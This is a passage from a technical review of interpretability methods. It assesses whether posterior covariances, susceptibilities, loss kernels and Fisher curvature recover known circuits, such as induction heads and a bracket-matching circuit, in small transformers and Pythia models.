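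Superposition also creates connections that serve no purpose. Many of the virtual weights, which are the effective weights between pairs of features, are side effects of storing the features in too few dimensions. Olah and colleagues call these interference weights. They compared two toy models, trained from different random seeds, that each stored 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

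In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), also from Anthropic, found such weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights, trained on ordinary text and code. They rewrote the model in terms of tokens, positions, output scores and features extracted from its MLP layer, which gave about 331 million virtual weights. On the direct path from the token "IN" to the outputs, the largest weight raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight makes the predictions worse whenever it affects them, but it persists because other paths usually outweigh it.

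Turner and colleagues used the Fisher matrix of the output probabilities to estimate how much removing each virtual weight would change the predictions. By this measure, the "utions" weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats and worked far better than removing the smallest ones. A weight's size is therefore a poor guide to its function, which is another reason to rescale by function change. At moderate levels of effectiveness, however, the measure doesn't separate helpful weights from harmful ones.

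In a random sample of the virtual weights, tens of percent had a reliably helpful effect on the loss. That implies tens of millions of helpful connections in a model with 2.9 million weights, so each real weight must take part in many of them. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different set of features would give a sparser description. Even so, the 256 numbers that represent "IN" help determine its direct connections to all 4,096 output tokens, so a sampler that moves one of those numbers changes nearly all of these connections at once. If the 256 numbers were free to move in every direction, the covariance between two of these connections would be the dot product of the two output tokens' vectors, divided by γ. Tokens with similar vectors would appear to belong together because their connections share these numbers, whether or not the connections did anything useful. Neither Anthropic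 study sampled a posterior, so the strength of this effect in practice is unknown.

One control is to sample the posterior separately on different subsets of the data. In the three-weight example, s correlates with a on the first kind of input and with b on the second, which shows that s is shared. Grouping methods that allow overlap can then place s in both circuits. Another control is to train a second network from a different seed, match its features to those of the first, and keep only the connections that appear in both networks.

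| Source | Sign in the matrix | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Blocks that follow neurons, rows of a weight matrix or attention heads | Repeat on an untrained network of the same shape |
| Rescaling symmetry | A neuron's incoming and outgoing weights move in opposition, in proportion to their trained values | Rescale the neurons at random without changing the function, or use invariant products |
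| Permutation symmetry | Structure within a layer averages out when samples from different networks are pooled | Match the neurons before pooling or comparing |
| Flat directions | Variances close to 1/γ, and leading principal components that differ between sets of chains | Halve γ, or rescale by function change |
| Superposition | One weight correlates strongly with two otherwise separate groups, or the groups merge | Sample on subsets of the data, allow overlapping groups, and compare seeds |

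## Results: grouping attention heads by their responses to data

The most direct test of grouping heads by posterior covariances uses a network whose parts researchers had already identified in other ways. Baker and colleagues tested whether the heads in the induction circuit of the transformer with two layers of eight attention heads respond to data in a distinctive way. They used susceptibilities, which are sign-reversed covariances between the rise in loss from moving one head's weights and the loss on one token. The results therefore measure how similarly two heads respond to tokens, not whether their weights move together.

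### Where the known roles come from

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, had classified all 16 heads of this network. They started from the attention patterns. In the first layer, heads 0:1 and 0:4 attend to the previous token and head 0:5 attends to the current one. In the second layer, 1:6 and 1:7 are induction heads. (The first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero.)

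They then ablated each head by replacing its output with its average, and searched 100,000 text samples for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. A program tried to match each token to a known pattern, such as a repeated sequence, a closing bracket, a pair like "neither" and "nor", or a common phrase. They labeled each head with the pattern that explained the largest share of its tokens, even if that share was less than half. Bracket-like patterns explained 98% of the tokens for head 1:5, but only 43% for 1:3 and 23% for 0:7, so the labels for 1:3 and 0:7 rest partly on reading the examples by hand. The 11 heads outside the induction circuit, including these three, are called multigram heads because ablating them mostly harms the prediction of common token sequences.

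Wang and colleagues also estimated a refined local learning coefficient for each head, which is nβ times the average rise in loss when a sampler moves only that head's weights. This is an average, not a covariance. They clustered the heads by the shapes of their coefficient curves over training, and the clusters matched the head types. At the end of training, second-layer heads with low coefficients tended to follow simple rules, such as induction or bracket matching, while those with high coefficients had memorized more sequences.

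The coefficient also led to a correct prediction. The two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients on general text, but head 1:6 had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code, which suggested that it specializes in code. Ablating it mainly harmed performance on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates of the coefficient more than the values. The attention patterns and ablations don't require posterior samples, so they are a fair standard for judging the susceptibilities.

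### What the principal components separate

Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets, including computer code, patents, court opinions, emails and mathematics problems. For each layer they built a matrix with one row per token and one column per head, standardized the columns, and computed the principal components. To interpret a component, they checked which of six token patterns were common among the tokens with the most extreme scores on it.

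| Component | Variance, layer 0 | Variance, layer 1 | Heads | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | All nearly alike | Word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets against word starts and spaces |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit against the rest | Repeated sequences against word endings |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Bracket heads and some others | Mainly closing brackets |

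The first component gives almost the same weight to every head. Its share of the variance implies that the average correlation between two heads' responses is about 0.95 in the first layer and 0.99 in the second. Any ordinary correlation threshold would therefore put all the heads in a layer into one group. Baker and colleagues think this component reflects what the model has learned about where words begin and end.

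The heads may also look alike because their estimates share a term, each token's average excess loss when all the weights move. That term would be large for tokens that the trained model predicts well but a damaged model predicts poorly, which could include word endings and closing brackets. But Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's susceptibility and its loss, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation.

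The main result is the second component, which gives positive weights to heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 in the first layer and 1:6 and 1:7 in the second, and negative weights to the other eleven heads. The heads with positive weights are exactly those in the known circuit, if one includes the current-token head. Baker and colleagues found the same separation in three more networks, trained from different random seeds, in which different heads had these roles.

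| Network | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Seed 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| Seed 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| Seed 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

There are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, so finding the correct division in both layers of four networks is very unlikely to be luck. The numbering of the heads can't explain this result either, because the heads occupy different positions in each network.

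Although the second component explains a small share of the total variance, it accounts for much of what remains after the first is removed: 39% in the first layer and 45% in the second. An even split among the seven remaining components would give each 14%. The induction circuit is thus the clearest difference among heads that otherwise respond almost identically. The second component also changed little across ten independent draws of tokens. That check covers the choice of tokens but not the noise in the posterior samples. The agreement between separately trained networks is better evidence on that point.

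Baker and colleagues' interpretation of the sign of the susceptibilities is harder to accept. They read positive values as suppression, but nearly all heads have positive values on repeated sequences, and even the values for 1:6, an induction head, shift upward on these sequences. By that reading, an induction head would suppress induction. The expected sign appears only after one removes the response that all the heads share.

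It is also unclear whether someone who didn't know the circuit would have found it this way. The second component would have led them to five heads and to repeated sequences, and those heads are a good candidate module. However, Wang and colleagues had already defined an induction pattern as one of their six token patterns. The component also gives little information about the 11 multigram heads. It had to have both signs, so these heads could have been grouped together only because they don't belong to the circuit. Wang and colleagues do have separate evidence that some of them cooperate. Head 1:5 became worse at closing nested brackets when they disrupted its input from the first-layer multigram heads.

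The third component is less convincing. Five heads have positive weights, including all three bracket heads. Another of the five, 1:4, specializes in verb-particle combinations, and Baker and colleagues are unsure why it is there. Five heads chosen at random from the 16 would include all three bracket heads about once in 56 tries. That is suggestive, but with several components and patterns to compare, we should expect an occasional match this good by chance.

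### Checks on the susceptibilities

Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with ablation, token by token, for heads 0:0 and 1:2 on code and mathematics. They found a negligible correlation between a token's susceptibility and its rise in loss after ablation, and they conclude that susceptibilities provide information that ablation doesn't. Pure noise would give the same result, but another check makes that explanation unlikely. Averaging the susceptibilities of individual tokens over a dataset predicted the separately measured susceptibility to the whole dataset, with a correlation of 0.958 and a slope of 9.8, close to the theoretical value of 10. Neither head belongs to the induction circuit, so the comparison doesn't show whether the two methods agree token by token for the heads in that circuit, which matter most here.

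Susceptibilities also depend on context. For head 0:0 on scientific papers, the token "to" has positive susceptibilities in ordinary English and negative ones inside typesetting commands. Susceptibilities have no simple relation to a head's direct effect on the model's output scores, which is another common measure.

A second analysis used susceptibilities to whole datasets at 29 points in training. Three components explained 98% of the variance. The second component had 0:1 at one end and the six multigram heads of the second layer at the other. The third had the induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, on the same side as 0:2 and 0:7, and opposite 0:0 and 0:5. Baker and colleagues consider this broadly consistent with their main result, and it separates the induction heads from the multigram heads in the second layer. But the five-head circuit doesn't reappear as a group, because 0:5 is opposite the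 induction heads. Together, the two analyses therefore support the division within the second layer better than the link between the two layers.

### How the groups form during training

*Embryology of a Language Model* followed the susceptibilities of 260,000 tokens through training. The first principal component explained 98.8% of the variance at step 900 and 95.2% by the end, at step 49,900, so the heads responded almost identically at first and gradually became more different.

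The induction circuit emerged at about the time expected from attention-based scores, which show most of the induction heads' development between steps 9,000 and 17,500. Over the same steps, the share of variance that the second component explained among repeated-sequence tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

When this study put the heads of both layers into one matrix, the second component now had mostly positive weights in the first layer and negative weights in the second. Grouping heads by sign would therefore recover the layers instead of putting the circuit's five heads together. The circuit was still visible in the sizes of the weights. The previous-token and current-token heads had the largest weights in the first layer, and the induction heads had the least negative ones in the second. In the original analysis, researchers had joined the two halves of the circuit themselves because both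 responded distinctively to repeated sequences.

Wang and colleagues also found an unexpected fin-shaped cluster of spacing tokens when they plotted tokens by their susceptibilities. They used UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions while trying to keep neighbours close, so tokens with similar susceptibilities tend to appear near each other. The fin extended from the main body of the plot, and tokens further along it tended to follow longer runs of spaces, which suggests that the model counts spaces. UMAP can create false clusters, so they ignored any feature that disappeared when they varied the number of neighbours UMAP considers from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000. The fin also appeared in all four networks.

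No one has explained how the network does this counting, which may involve many heads. The fin does not appear in the first three principal components. It shows that susceptibilities can reveal unexpected behaviour, but it is a group of tokens, and no one has identified the weights behind it.

### Changing the data to change the circuit

All of this evidence is correlational. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried an intervention, using the susceptibility matrix to choose changes to the training data. Let χ be the matrix with one row per head and one column per token. Up to a constant, a small change dh in the weight given to each token changes the posterior averages of the heads' observables by

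dμ = χ dh.

The smallest change in the data that produces a desired change dμ is dh = χ⁺dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, if that change is achievable. When dμ is one of χ's patterns across heads, dh is the matching pattern across tokens. Strengthening the induction circuit therefore involves giving more weight to tokens at the repeated-sequence end of the second component.

Wang and Murfet scored enough tokens for about 4,000 training steps, then trained new networks of the same design on them for up to about 20,000 steps, repeating the data as needed. They multiplied the loss on tokens with strongly negative scores by 0, 1, 2 or 4, left the loss on tokens with positive scores unchanged, and varied the multiplier gradually for scores in between. They trained four networks at each setting, and the shares of variance below come from the first of each four.

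| Weight on the selected tokens | Induction heads | Variance explained by the second component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none form | 0.98% |
| 1 | One, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Form earlier | 2.88% |
| 4 | Form earlier, often three | 2.16% |

The circuit changed in the predicted direction, which is good evidence that the selected tokens cause it to form. But the share of variance is a poor measure of the circuit's strength, because it was lower at a weight of 4 than at a weight of 1.

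The experiment tests the grouping of heads much less directly. Induction heads predict repeated sequences, so removing the loss on those sequences should prevent the heads from forming, whatever method identifies the repeated tokens. None of the four settings reweighted tokens chosen by a simple rule, such as the second occurrence of an uncommon pair, so the experiment doesn't show what the susceptibilities added. The scores also came from the matrix that combines both layers, whose second component mainly separates the layers. Wang and Murfet describe this component as a balance between the induction circuit and the rest of the model, not as the circuit alone.

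More fundamentally, retraining produces new networks in which the heads can take on different roles, so it can't show whether the five heads of the original network depend on one another. Testing that would require intervening on those heads. Suppressing or amplifying the selected tokens also wasn't entirely selective. Suppression changed the responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets, and both interventions raised the loss on the original data.

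In a second experiment, small transformers learned to recognize correctly nested parentheses. The training data left out sequences that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are wrongly nested. A network could get every training example right by either checking the nesting or counting the parentheses, and its answers on the omitted sequences showed which rule it had learned. Wang and Murfet computed susceptibilities for whole networks that had learned each rule. They looked for examples that would raise the local learning coefficient of one solution more than the other's, since the theory predicts that training favours the solution with the lower coefficient.

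Adding sequences that were almost correctly nested raised the coefficient of the nesting solution, as predicted, and all 100 retrained networks learned to count. Adding sequences with almost equal counts shifted the networks toward nesting, as intended, and their average accuracy on the omitted sequences rose from 0.31 to 0.50. However, these sequences were expected to raise the coefficient of the counting solution, and the coefficients of both solutions fell, with that of the nesting solution falling further. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for the linear approximation. Because the observable was the loss of the whole network, this experiment tests the choice between two solutions and doesn't test groups within a network.

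### Larger models

The computation required is one obstacle to repeating this work on larger models. Scoring the tokens for the induction experiment took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times as much computation as training the network. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall as models grow, and suggest training a second model to predict the scores.

Interpretation may be the harder problem. Baker and colleagues reported only how much compute their runs on Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters took. They don't expect principal components alone to be enough for models that have learned more complex patterns. In 2026, Gordon and colleagues applied susceptibilities to the 14-million-parameter Pythia model to group tokens rather than heads.

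Ji and colleagues ran the broadest sweep of a larger model. They sampled all 144 attention heads and MLP layers of Pythia-1B, each complete layer, and the full model at 154 points in training, for a total of 49,588 measurements across two versions of the bracket task. But they recorded average changes in loss, which can't show whether two heads respond to the same tokens, and their chains moved far outside the neighbourhood of the trained weights.

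## Results: grouping inputs by shared changes in loss

A more indirect approach starts with inputs rather than the list of attention heads used to pick out the induction circuit. If two inputs rely on the same weights, randomly disturbing those weights should increase the loss on both, so inputs whose losses rise and fall together across posterior samples may depend on the same circuit. This method groups the inputs, but researchers still have to find the weights behind each group.

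For small disturbances, the covariance between the losses on inputs z and z′ is

Cov(ℓ_z, ℓ_z′) ≈ ∇ℓ_zᵀ Σ ∇ℓ_z′,

where Σ is the weight covariance. Each pair of inputs gives a single number that adds up contributions from the whole network. A high value means that the two gradients overlap, directly or through correlated weights, but it doesn't show where.

Inputs that use the same weights can also end up in different groups. Suppose a network has one weight w, trained to w = 1, and the losses on two inputs are ½(w − 1.5)² and ½(w − 0.5)². A small increase in w lowers one loss and raises the other. If w varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the losses have a correlation of −0.96, and a method that groups positively correlated inputs would put these two in different groups.

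### Loss traces in an arithmetic network

*Interpreting Complexity* (2025), a blog post, describes a two-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 10 and multiplication modulo 29. Both tasks used the same number tokens, and full stops marked the operation. There are only 100 possible additions but 841 multiplications, so the researchers repeated the additions to give the tasks equal weight during sampling. They ran SGLD for 1,000 steps and recorded a loss trace for each input x,

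T(x)_t = ℓ_x(w_t) − ℓ_x(w*),

which is the change in its loss at each step t. They then plotted the traces using t-SNE, a method similar to UMAP.

The inputs separated by task, and the additions separated further by answer. Multiplications by zero formed two clusters, one for one-digit numbers and one for two-digit numbers. Most other multiplications formed one large cluster, but those with two one-digit numbers and a one-digit answer joined the addition clusters.

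The researchers suggest that the network reuses part of its addition circuit for easy multiplications and has a separate circuit that checks for zeros, but they acknowledge that they don't know how the network implements any of this. Shared tokens could also explain why some multiplications were grouped with the additions, because these are exactly the multiplications that use only the digits 0 to 9. Disturbing the output weights for the token "6" would change the losses on 2 + 4 and 2 × 3 together, even if separate circuits computed the two answers. Every answer in the two zero clusters is zero, so the output token can't explain why there are two, but the input tokens might.

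The clusters also depended on the temperature. At a high temperature (a low nβ), the additions formed a single blob, while the multiplications split into a few large groups by the number of digits, the presence of a zero, and whether the answer was below 10, in the tens or in the twenties. At lower temperatures, both tasks split into smaller groups by answer, and more multiplications moved close to additions. The post's detailed descriptions agree on this pattern, though one later sentence gives the opposite. The researchers propose that different temperatures damage circuits of different importance and so reveal structure at different scales. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Lowering nβ also weakens the loss relative to the pull toward the trained weights, so at high temperatures the groups may depend less on the loss landscape.

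A commenter questioned treating a trace as a vector, because a trace mixes steps from before and after the chain settles, and draws from a settled chain should ideally be unrelated. The reply was that correlations within a trace don't matter here. All the losses at a given step come from the same disturbed network, so the dot product of two traces estimates the posterior average of the product of their loss changes. Traces from different chains don't share a network at each step, so comparing them would only multiply the average rise in one loss by the average rise in the other. With several chains, one should compute covariances within each chain and then average them, provided the chains give similar estimates.

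This reply is right about correlations within a trace. However, it assumes that the chain has settled, but the traces include the early steps. In the same discussion, the post's author speculated that clustering might work so well because imperfect SGLD makes the steps of one run cover a range of temperatures. If so, better sampling might remove some of the clusters.

The dot product isn't quite a covariance either, because a trace measures changes from the original loss, not from its own mean. If two losses fluctuate independently but each rises on average by five times its standard deviation, their traces have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Scaling each trace to unit length, as the researchers often did, doesn't correct this.

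This matters for another experiment in the post, in which the researchers trained a digit classifier with 10% of its labels deliberately wrong. The mislabelled images formed their own cluster. At low temperatures, their losses stayed high and fairly steady, so their traces could look alike without any shared weights. The researchers suspect that the network memorizes these images through independent mechanisms that work in similar ways.

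### The loss kernel

Adam and colleagues avoid the problem with the mean by using their loss kernel K, the covariance between the losses on two inputs. K is closely related to the Bayesian influence function, which is the change in an observable's posterior average when one training example gets more weight. This is the same kind of response as a susceptibility. If the observable is the loss on another input, the influence is −K, so researchers can use the same samples to trace a prediction back to training examples or to group inputs.

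Adam and colleagues tested the kernel on a problem with partly known structure by training a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97. They gave each task its own tokens to encourage separate circuits. They ran 30 chains with nβ = 500 and γ = 30,000 and computed K for 5,000 inputs from each task. The covariances between tasks were close to zero, while those within a task were much larger. A UMAP plot showed one cluster for each task and a small third cluster for divisions of zero.

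The factorization argument predicts this result for tasks that use separate weights. But the separate tokens guarantee some of the separation, because each task has its own rows in the embedding and output matrices. Noise in those rows can hardly make the two tasks' losses covary, whatever happens in the layers between. Adam and colleagues say they don't understand the network well enough to know whether its circuits are separate. In the other arithmetic network, where the tasks shared tokens, some inputs from different tasks did cluster together.

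For a larger test, they used the image classifier Inception-v1 and 10,000 images from ImageNet. The known structure is a tree of categories rather than a set of circuits. ImageNet takes its 1,000 labels from WordNet, a database that places terriers under dogs, dogs under mammals, and so on. The kernel separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and formed smaller groups such as birds and musical instruments.

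Adam and colleagues measured agreement with WordNet using a ratio they call lift. For each image, they took as neighbours the 30 images with the most highly correlated losses, excluding images with the same label. They counted how often the labels of an image and its neighbour shared a category at a given depth in the tree, and divided by how often this happens for random pairs. The ratio was above 1, so neighbours shared categories more often than random pairs did. It was larger for more specific labels and peaked at intermediate depths. They report curves rather than a single score.

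The agreement with WordNet depended on γ. At γ = 100, neighbours tended to have similar average colours. As γ increased toward 1,300, colour mattered less and WordNet categories mattered more. The kernel changed little between γ = 900 and γ = 1,500, which is reassuring, but choosing γ to best match WordNet would itself produce some of the agreement.

The main experiment used γ = 4,000 and nβ = 20, so localization outweighed the loss in every direction with curvature below 200. Much of the kernel may therefore reflect only similar gradients. The control run without the loss gradient would measure this effect.

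Adam and colleagues also trained the classifier with 1,000 images mislabelled. These images formed a distinct cluster, and the variance of their losses averaged 2.14, compared with 1.11 for normal images. Random mislabelled images have little content in common and don't all have the same label, so this cluster is harder to attribute to shared content or labels than the others are. Still, the losses on memorized images might all rise whenever the weights move unusually far from their trained values, even if the network stores each image in different weights.

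### Token clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues grouped tokens by their susceptibilities across 32 components of Pythia-14M instead of by the covariance between their losses. Two tokens are close if they respond similarly to disturbances of the same components, even if their losses don't covary directly. The clustering procedure described earlier found 510 clusters.

Most of the clusters are easy to interpret. A language model wrote the labels and the researchers reviewed them. They also checked 30 random members from each of 12 clusters. In seven of these clusters, more than 90% of the members fit the theme, and only one cluster had fewer than 75% that clearly fit. The researchers had chosen some of the 12 as illustrations, so typical clusters may be somewhat less clear.

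The clusters reflect how a token is used as well as which token it is. Asterisks used for multiplication are in different clusters from asterisks used to mark italics, and opening quotation marks are separate from closing ones. Different tokens with the same role can also appear together, such as the variable names h, u and y after a multiplication sign. Many clusters are very specific, though, such as one for the digit 2 used as an exponent.

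As a control, Gordon and colleagues set nβ to zero, which replaces the posterior with plain Gaussian noise around the trained weights. The components then responded more alike, with the first principal component explaining 87% of the variance instead of 71%. The clustering procedure found 288 clusters instead of 510, and opening and closing quotation marks were no longer separate. The loss landscape therefore contributes to the results. But plain noise still produced more than half as many clusters, so a coherent cluster alone is not evidence that the posterior was needed.

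They also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. None was available for Pythia-14M, so they used one for each of three middle layers of the larger Pythia-70M. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features.

The search for matching features used up to 30 tokens from each cluster, along with about 60 tokens of text surrounding each one. A feature counted as active on a token if its activation was at least 0.1 and in the top tenth for that stretch of text. It matched the cluster if it was active on at least 80% of the sampled tokens. By this definition, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. Almost all the matching features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other, randomly chosen clusters. For example, one feature was active on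 90% of the tokens in a cluster of "True" and "False" answers to mathematics problems, but on only 0.2% of the comparison tokens.

Matches this specific are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't show that a cluster and a feature reflect the same mechanism, because the two can match just by involving the same token. For example, three separate clusters of the word "and" all match a single feature, which may recognize the word without distinguishing the contexts that put it in different clusters.

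There are several possible reasons why the other half had no match:

- **Different models.** The two models may have learned different patterns, or Pythia-70M may represent a pattern in a layer that the comparison left out.
- **Several features for one cluster.** A large cluster of prepositions has no match, perhaps because separate features recognize "to", "by" and "in". The cluster might then reflect a grammatical role that no single feature captures, or it might just be a mixture.
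- **Overlapping patterns.** Each token belongs to at most one cluster, but several features can be active on it at once. Gordon and colleagues give this as a reason not to read too much into the match rate.
- **Errors in the clustering.** Noisy susceptibilities or a poorly placed boundary could create a group that corresponds to nothing in the model.

The comparison can't distinguish between these. Repeating it with autoencoders trained on Pythia-14M itself would at least rule out differences between the models.

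Gordon and colleagues offer some evidence against errors in the clustering. When they recomputed the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the tokens in the original clusters still tended to be close together, while random sets of tokens did not. But every model was given the same tokens and contexts, so similarities in content within each cluster could produce this result even if the models used different circuits.

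### From groups of inputs to weights

Untrained networks give the clearest evidence that inputs can share changes in loss without sharing a learned circuit. In the digit experiment from *Interpreting Complexity*, images clustered tightly by label before training. Adam and colleagues recovered the labels perfectly after running SGLD for 10 steps on an untrained model. Both papers attribute this to noise in the output layer, which raises or lowers a label's score for all inputs at once.

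The formula for small disturbances shows how this happens. Let h be the vector of activations that enters the output layer, and let e be the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the output weights is ehᵀ. If independent noise of variance s² disturbs only these weights, then

Cov(ℓ_z, ℓ_z′) ≈ s² (e·e′)(h·h′).

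An untrained network with C labels gives each label a probability of about 1/C, so e·e′ is about 1 − 1/C for two inputs with the same label and about −1/C for two with different labels. For ten digits, these values are about 0.9 and −0.1. In a ReLU network, h·h′ is never negative, so inputs group by label before the network has learned anything.

Similar content has its effect through h·h′, which is large when two inputs produce similar activations. After Adam and colleagues prevented images with the same label from counting as neighbours, the untrained classifier showed almost no structure. In a trained network, however, the output layer can also link images with different labels. If the network mistakenly gives some probability to "wolf" for both a husky and a malamute, noise in the output weights for "wolf" will tend to move both losses together. This could explain some of the agreement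 with WordNet. It is less of a problem for the Pythia-14M clusters because the samplers for individual attention heads leave the output matrix fixed, but losses on tokens in similar contexts could still change together.

To test whether shared tokens or a shared circuit causes the groups, a researcher could train one transformer on two operations, each written in two vocabularies, and compute the loss kernel twice, first with all the weights free to move and then with the embedding and output matrices fixed. If shared tokens cause the groups, inputs should group by vocabulary, and the grouping should weaken once those matrices are fixed. If a shared circuit causes them, the losses on inputs that use the same operation should still covary across vocabularies.

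The network might learn a separate circuit for each vocabulary, in which case grouping by vocabulary would be correct. One version of the experiment should therefore include a circuit that both vocabularies are known to use, such as a trained addition network built into the larger one.

To find the weights behind a group, a researcher could vary the weights of one component at a time and see which components reproduce the covariance between losses within the group. Ablating those components should raise the loss on the group's inputs much more than on inputs with similar content and the same outputs. *Interpreting Complexity* lists two related tests as future work: looking for clusters that correspond to known circuits, such as induction heads, and ablating circuits to see how the clusters change.

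## Results: weight coupling compared with ablation

The most direct test of whether covariance reveals modules would be to sample a network's posterior, cluster the covariance of its raw weights, and ablate each cluster to see what it does. A brief literature search found no study that does this, though one may exist. The evidence so far is indirect.

Several studies have used parts of this approach. Kobialka et al. sampled raw weights but didn't group them into modules. Baker et al. and Adam et al. also drew posterior samples, but their covariances involve losses. Other researchers have grouped neurons without a posterior. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) uses only the trained weights to divide neurons into sets with strong connections within them and weak connections between them. The pruned networks were often more modular than about 99.7% of random networks with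 the same sparsity and distribution of weights. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that trained networks usually cluster better than untrained ones, and often better than copies with each layer's weights shuffled.

*Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) groups hidden units by how similar their functions are. Measures of how a unit responds to the input ("upstream") gave consistently different modules from measures of its effect on the output ("downstream"). A weight's gradient is the product of the incoming activation and the backpropagated error, so weight covariance mixes both kinds of information. It isn't obvious which grouping it should reproduce.

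Two studies from November 2026 come closer by measuring the curvature that determines the weight covariance and comparing it with interventions, although neither clusters weights.

### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues gave Pythia-1B strings of correctly nested brackets of four types and scored its predictions wherever the next token was a closing bracket. A simple program can solve this task with a stack, a list to which it adds each opening bracket and from which it deletes the bracket once it is closed. The correct closing bracket always matches the last item. The model ranked the correct bracket first among all tokens at 59.5% of positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

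They found the circuit with interventions alone. They set each of the 144 components' outputs to zero in turn, then restored components to an ablated model until it recovered 80% of its original preference for the correct bracket over a wrong one. They used attention patterns and further interventions to assign roles to 26 components. The eight heads and the MLP layer at the start of the model encode the token, and five MLP layers and three heads keep track of the stack. Five later heads read off the type of bracket needed, one MLP layer turns it into a closing bracket, and the last three MLP layers adjust the prediction.

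The circuit held up well on new strings. Removing the stack information from the components that write it cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same dimension left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. The circuit was found without using curvature or posterior samples, so it is a fair standard for judging both.

### Curvature and ablation during training

For each component, Ji and colleagues computed half the trace of its Fisher matrix F, which they call the Fisher trace. It measures how fast the predictions change, on average, when random noise moves the component's weights. In the Gaussian approximation, with the inverse temperature τ and noise radius r used earlier, the weight covariance is

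(τF + I/r²)⁻¹ ≈ r²I − τr⁴F,

where the second form holds if τ is small. The trace therefore measures how much the loss narrows the component's weights in total. It can't show which weights move together, because that information is in the off-diagonal entries.

They measured this at all 154 released points in Pythia-1B's training and compared it with the effect of ablating the component, measured as the divergence from the original predictions. The table gives median correlations between changes from one point to the next, after removing the effects of the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. (The correlations for the last two rows also control for the Fisher trace.)

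| Quantity | With the component's own ablation effect | With the median ablation effect of all components |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Number of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Curvature along the output's scale | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The correlation was 0.51, and it was positive for 97% of components, but it mostly reflects a trend that the whole model shares. A component's trace followed the typical ablation effect almost as closely as it followed the component's own. Some of the match is specific to the component, since 82% of components had traces that matched their own ablation effect better than they typically matched another component's.

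The trend is shared partly because a component's curvature depends on the rest of the network. Ji and colleagues swapped groups of weights between points in training to see which ones changed the trace. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, the weights before it for 35%, and the remaining weights, mostly in later layers, for 44%. The covariance of a component's weights can therefore change even if the component stays the same.

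The last row of the table is for the single direction that scales the component's whole output up or down. Ablation scales the output to zero, so a correlation of 0.97 isn't surprising. Curvature in this direction is the part that matters for ablation. After controlling for it, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with the ablation effect (0.07).

A direction is constrained if the loss clearly reduces the variance of the weights along it. The number of constrained directions is specific to the component and depends more directly on the shape of the weight covariance than any other quantity in the table. But it works worst for components inside the circuit, where it would be most useful. The correlation was only 0.09 for these 26 components, compared with 0.47 for the 118 outside the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component gains influence by having larger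 effects along directions that the loss already constrains, which doesn't raise the count.

At the end of training, they also ranked all 144 components by their estimated local learning coefficients, using posterior samples that kept the predictions nearly unchanged. This ranking correlated at 0.64 with the ranking by ablation effect (0.80 among the MLP layers and 0.51 among the heads). The sampling added little here, because the estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did (0.997).

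On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among heads it was −0.18. This test had 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 for the artificial strings, and the researchers had not identified the circuit on natural text. Shrinking each output by 1% instead of removing it gave a correlation of only 0.19, so the strength of the ablation doesn't explain the drop.

The correlations depended heavily on the choice of localization. The main experiment scaled the noise to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. Giving every weight noise of the same size, 0.001, raised the correlations to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The usual localized posterior, with one γ for all weights, is closer to the second version. But the second version also changed the overall amount of noise, so it isn't clear whether the correlations rose because of that or because the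 noise was uniform across weights.

### Eight heads that cover for one another

The eight heads in the first layer are a harder test because ablating them one at a time hides their joint role. Ji and colleagues measured the model's preference for the correct closing bracket by subtracting the output score of a wrong closing bracket from that of the correct one. Without ablation, this difference was about 3.5. At step 32,000, ablating all eight heads together lowered it by 2.80, while the reductions from ablating each head alone added up to only 0.08.

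Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.22 with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects and 0.03 with changes in their joint effect. Both effects were measured by the score difference, and the uncertainty intervals overlap. There is no sign that the summed trace captures the joint effect. The first correlation is 0.71 when the separate effects are measured by divergence, but comparing that with 0.03 exaggerates the contrast because the two correlations then use different measures of ablation.

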